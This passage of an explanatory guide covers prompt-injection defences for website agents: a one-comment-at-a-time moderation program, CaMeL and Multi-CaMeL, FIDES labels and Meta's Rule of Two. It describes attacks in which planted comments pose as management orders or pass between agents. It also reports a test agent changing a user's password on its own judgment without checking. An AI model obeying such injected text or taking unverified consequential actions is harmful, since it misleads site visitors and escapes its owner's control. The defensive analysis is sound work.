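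Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the model that reads untrusted text can return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a real one. The malicious file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

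### The magazine's comment queue

Comment moderation suits this design unusually well, because the owner needs only a short answer about each comment. The magazine's queue could work like this:

1. Each morning, a small program fetches the nine waiting comments and their numbers. The program is ordinary code and contains no language model.
2. For each comment, the program starts a new session with a reading model. It supplies the owner's moderation policy and the text of that one comment. The model has no tools and no login.
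3. The model can return only "approve", "hold" or "spam". A technique called constrained decoding prevents a model from producing anything outside a set format. The program also checks the answer and treats anything unexpected as "hold".
4. The program applies the verdict to the comment it has just sent. It already has the comment's number, so the model never supplies one.

Even if the reading model mistakes the planted paragraph about the ticket price for an order from the management, it can give only one of three answers, and the program has no instruction that edits a post. The attacker can cause at most a wrong verdict on that comment. The planted comment also can't get an advertisement further down the queue approved, because the advertisement goes to a separate session. It might have done so when the agent received all nine comments in one batch.

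An attacker who keeps trying also gains much less than before. If each comment has a 1% chance of success, posting one a day for a year would still produce three or four wrong verdicts on average, but they would apply only to the attacker's own comments, and the published posts would not change.

A wrong verdict can still mislead visitors. If the program approves the planted comment, they will see a notice under the post that appears to come from the magazine's management and gives a price of £15. The owner can reduce this risk by having the program hold any comment that contains a link or an amount of money, whatever the model's verdict.

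Small changes to the program could weaken the protection. The model may need to see the comment a reply responds to in order to judge the reply, but then the author of that comment can influence the verdict on every reply to it. The owner might also ask the program to hide a post after five readers report an error in it. Someone could then hide any post by leaving five comments, with or without an injection.

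Having each comment read separately also has a drawback for the owner, because a model that saw the whole queue could notice that six comments came from one campaign. She could have the program look for repeated phrases or addresses, but it would miss a campaign whose authors had varied their wording.

### CaMeL

The moderation program is safe partly because a person wrote it for a single job. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has a language model write a new program for each request. It works as follows:

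1. A planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a second model that has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.
4. Each variable carries a record of where its value came from and who may read it.
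5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against security policies, which are small pieces of code.

For example, a policy might stop an agent from emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Willison welcomed CaMeL partly because it addressed a flaw in his own two-model design.

CaMeL guarantees that the agent's tool calls follow a program the planning model finished before any untrusted text arrived. Untrusted text can still determine which branch of that program runs. For example, if the planning model writes "if a reader reports a wrong price, update the post", a comment can trigger the update. CaMeL would stop this only if a policy also checked where the new price came from.

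In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five models in systems where a coordinating agent passes work to specialised ones. They rebuilt AgentDojo for this purpose and ran 949 attack cases on each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is the researchers' extension of CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
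|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 but none for GPT-5.5, because every attack on GPT-5.5 failed even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed against GPT-5.5. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is its guarantee, which holds however strong the attack is.

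CaMeL provides this guarantee, but agents using it completed fewer tasks than agents without it on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output, and someone would have to do the same for a CMS.

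When each agent used CaMeL, all the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In one case, the user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites, one of which contained an injection. The injected text never reached the coordinating agent's planning model, but the coordinating agent included feedback based on that site in its message to the agent that handled Slack, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

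Multi-CaMeL prevents it by dividing each message between agents into two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instructions. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered the score by a further 3.2 points on average. The magazine would need the same separation if its moderating agent passed readers' complaints to its drafting agent. The drafting agent's planning model would then never receive the complaints as instructions, although the data could still contain a false price.

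CaMeL's records of where values came from are also incomplete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points to a gap when a program skips a branch. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no complaint" and changes it to "complaint" only if a comment mentions the price. If the comment doesn't mention it, the program skips that line and the variable's record doesn't list the comment as a source, even though the comment determined its value. An attacker could learn or influence a little this way, but could not add a new tool call to the program.

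### Labels that travel with the text

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels every piece of data the agent handles as trusted or untrusted, and also labels it with who may read it. Combined data takes the stricter label, so text based on both a staff member's post and a stranger's comment is untrusted. Before a consequential tool call, FIDES checks that no untrusted text could have influenced the model's choice.

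This rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because reading one comment blocks every consequential call for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids much of this by storing untrusted results as variables outside the planning model's context, as in Willison's design. The planning model can send a question about a variable to a second model, which has no tools, and limit the form of the answer. FIDES treats a yes-or-no answer as less dangerous than free text because it carries only one bit of information, so a policy can allow a consequential action to depend on it. By the same measure, a choice among the magazine's three verdicts carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

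Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion figures below are simple averages over the benchmark's four settings, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

With the checks on, FIDES stopped every attack but completed about 40% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. A better model reduced the loss. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1. The results for CaMeL also suggest that stronger models cope better with such restrictions, and GPT-4o and o1 are both old now.

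The zero came from a test in which the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a site owner has to decide which fields are untrusted without knowing where an attack will come from. The researchers also did not count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its tool calls or leaking anything. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect tool calls, but on a website the changed text may be what the attacker wanted. The version they tested also left out the restricted answers, so the results don't measure a design like the magazine's comment queue.

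### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quicker test. It lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrusted text.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

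The magazine's original agent had all three. It read strangers' comments, its account could open unpublished drafts, and it could change public pages. Removing its access to drafts would leave two, but wouldn't protect the ticket price, because the planted comment didn't need any private data.

Willison, posting as simonw, raised this objection in *New prompt injection papers* soon after Meta published the rule. He wrote that untrusted text and the power to change things can together do harm even without private data, although Meta's diagram marked that pair as "safe". One of the framework's authors accepted the criticism and revised the diagram, explaining that the rule was a minimum. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent some less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response.

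Meta could reply that a live website is itself a sensitive system, so an agent with an Editor account has all three properties even if it can't see the drafts. That reading gives the right answer for the magazine, but the rule still doesn't distinguish an agent that approves comments from one that rewrites pages, which is an important difference for a website.

### Safe actions and false text

After the fair, the owner wants to publish a post about what readers thought of it. The program fetches the approved comments, a reading model without tools summarises them, and the program saves the summary as a new post. The comments do not influence which tool runs or which post it creates.

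The comments do determine what the post contains, because the post is a summary of them. One comment might contain an instruction to write that the organisers have confirmed a price of £15 for next year. If the model follows it, the program will carry out the owner's plan exactly and publish a false statement. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in FIDES, where an email could cause the model that reads it to produce an empty summary.

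They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the content of a call to be trusted. That would block the false statement, but also every honest summary, because the summaries all come from readers' comments. The owner has to choose how much of the readers' text may reach the page.

| What the post contains | What the reading model returns | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A count of opinions, such as "31 readers enjoyed the fair" | One item from a fixed list for each comment | Put one comment in the wrong group |
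| Selected comments, quoted exactly under their writers' names | "Quote" or "leave out" for each comment | Get one comment quoted |
| A summary in the magazine's own voice | Free text | Put false statements in the magazine's voice |

Quoting seems the best compromise for a small magazine. A reader who lies about the price can still get the lie onto the page, but visitors can see that a reader wrote it. If the owner prefers a summary, she needs to approve the final text herself.

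Corrections raise the same problem. If a reader reports a misprint, the reading model can mark the comment as "reports an error", and the program can add it to a list for the owner. But if the reading model supplies the corrected wording and the program saves it, the reader's text ends up on the page again.

### Rules broken without an attacker

These designs separate the owner's instructions from everybody else's text, so they protect much less against a model that has read only the owner's instructions and still breaks them. In CaMeL, the planning model could write a program that changes a price against the owner's rule, and the interpreter would run it because no untrusted text had influenced the program.

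Something similar happened in the tests of FIDES, where the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged the transaction suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. This broke no policy because the agent had used only trusted data.

The magazine's comment queue protects against both failures because a person wrote the program and included no step that edits posts. If the model reading the comments ignores the moderation policy, it can misjudge comments but can't change a price. The model also receives the policy again with each comment, so the policy's influence can't fade over a long session.

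For an agent that edits posts, the owner's rule has to be in code. Labels could make the price-checking plugin more precise. A policy could allow a new amount only if all the text in the edit came from the stored post and the owner's message. It would allow the £15 she requested, but block the same £15 if it came from the planted comment or the honest reader.

Even this policy would miss a price that the model had made up, because FIDES gives a model's output the same label as the text it was working from. A price the model invents while reading only trusted text therefore counts as trusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do through a mistake or an injection.

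### What site owners can use now

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework included FIDES as an experimental feature. The example is an agent that sorts bug reports from the public, a task close to comment moderation. One of the agent's tools writes files, and FIDES blocks that tool while an untrusted report is in the agent's context, unless a person approves the call.

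Microsoft lists several limitations, the most serious of which for a website is that the software treats data as trusted unless a developer labels it untrusted. If a developer labelled comments but forgot the error log, for example, the software would trust any malicious text in the log, and the mistake might go unnoticed.

MCP servers can also send labels with the text they return. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, which can mark text from public projects as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. A CMS could not safely treat private text as trusted in the same way, because a freelancer's unpublished draft is private and may still contain an injection.

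Microsoft's published examples cover coding and office tools, not a CMS. WordPress.com's documented safeguards are its switches, account permissions and confirmations, while the MCP Adapter relies on permission checks. An owner who wants labels on WordPress will therefore probably need a developer. Microsoft has released a gateway that can add labels to existing MCP servers, but the developer has to describe each tool's output, write code to carry the labels through it, and choose a policy. Because the MCP Adapter has a single execution tool, the policy would also have to check which ability the agent requested.

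The comment queue is much easier to build. It needs a short program, access to a model and a WordPress account that can moderate comments. That account may still need permission to edit other people's posts, but this matters less because only the program has the password, and the model that reads the comments can't use it.
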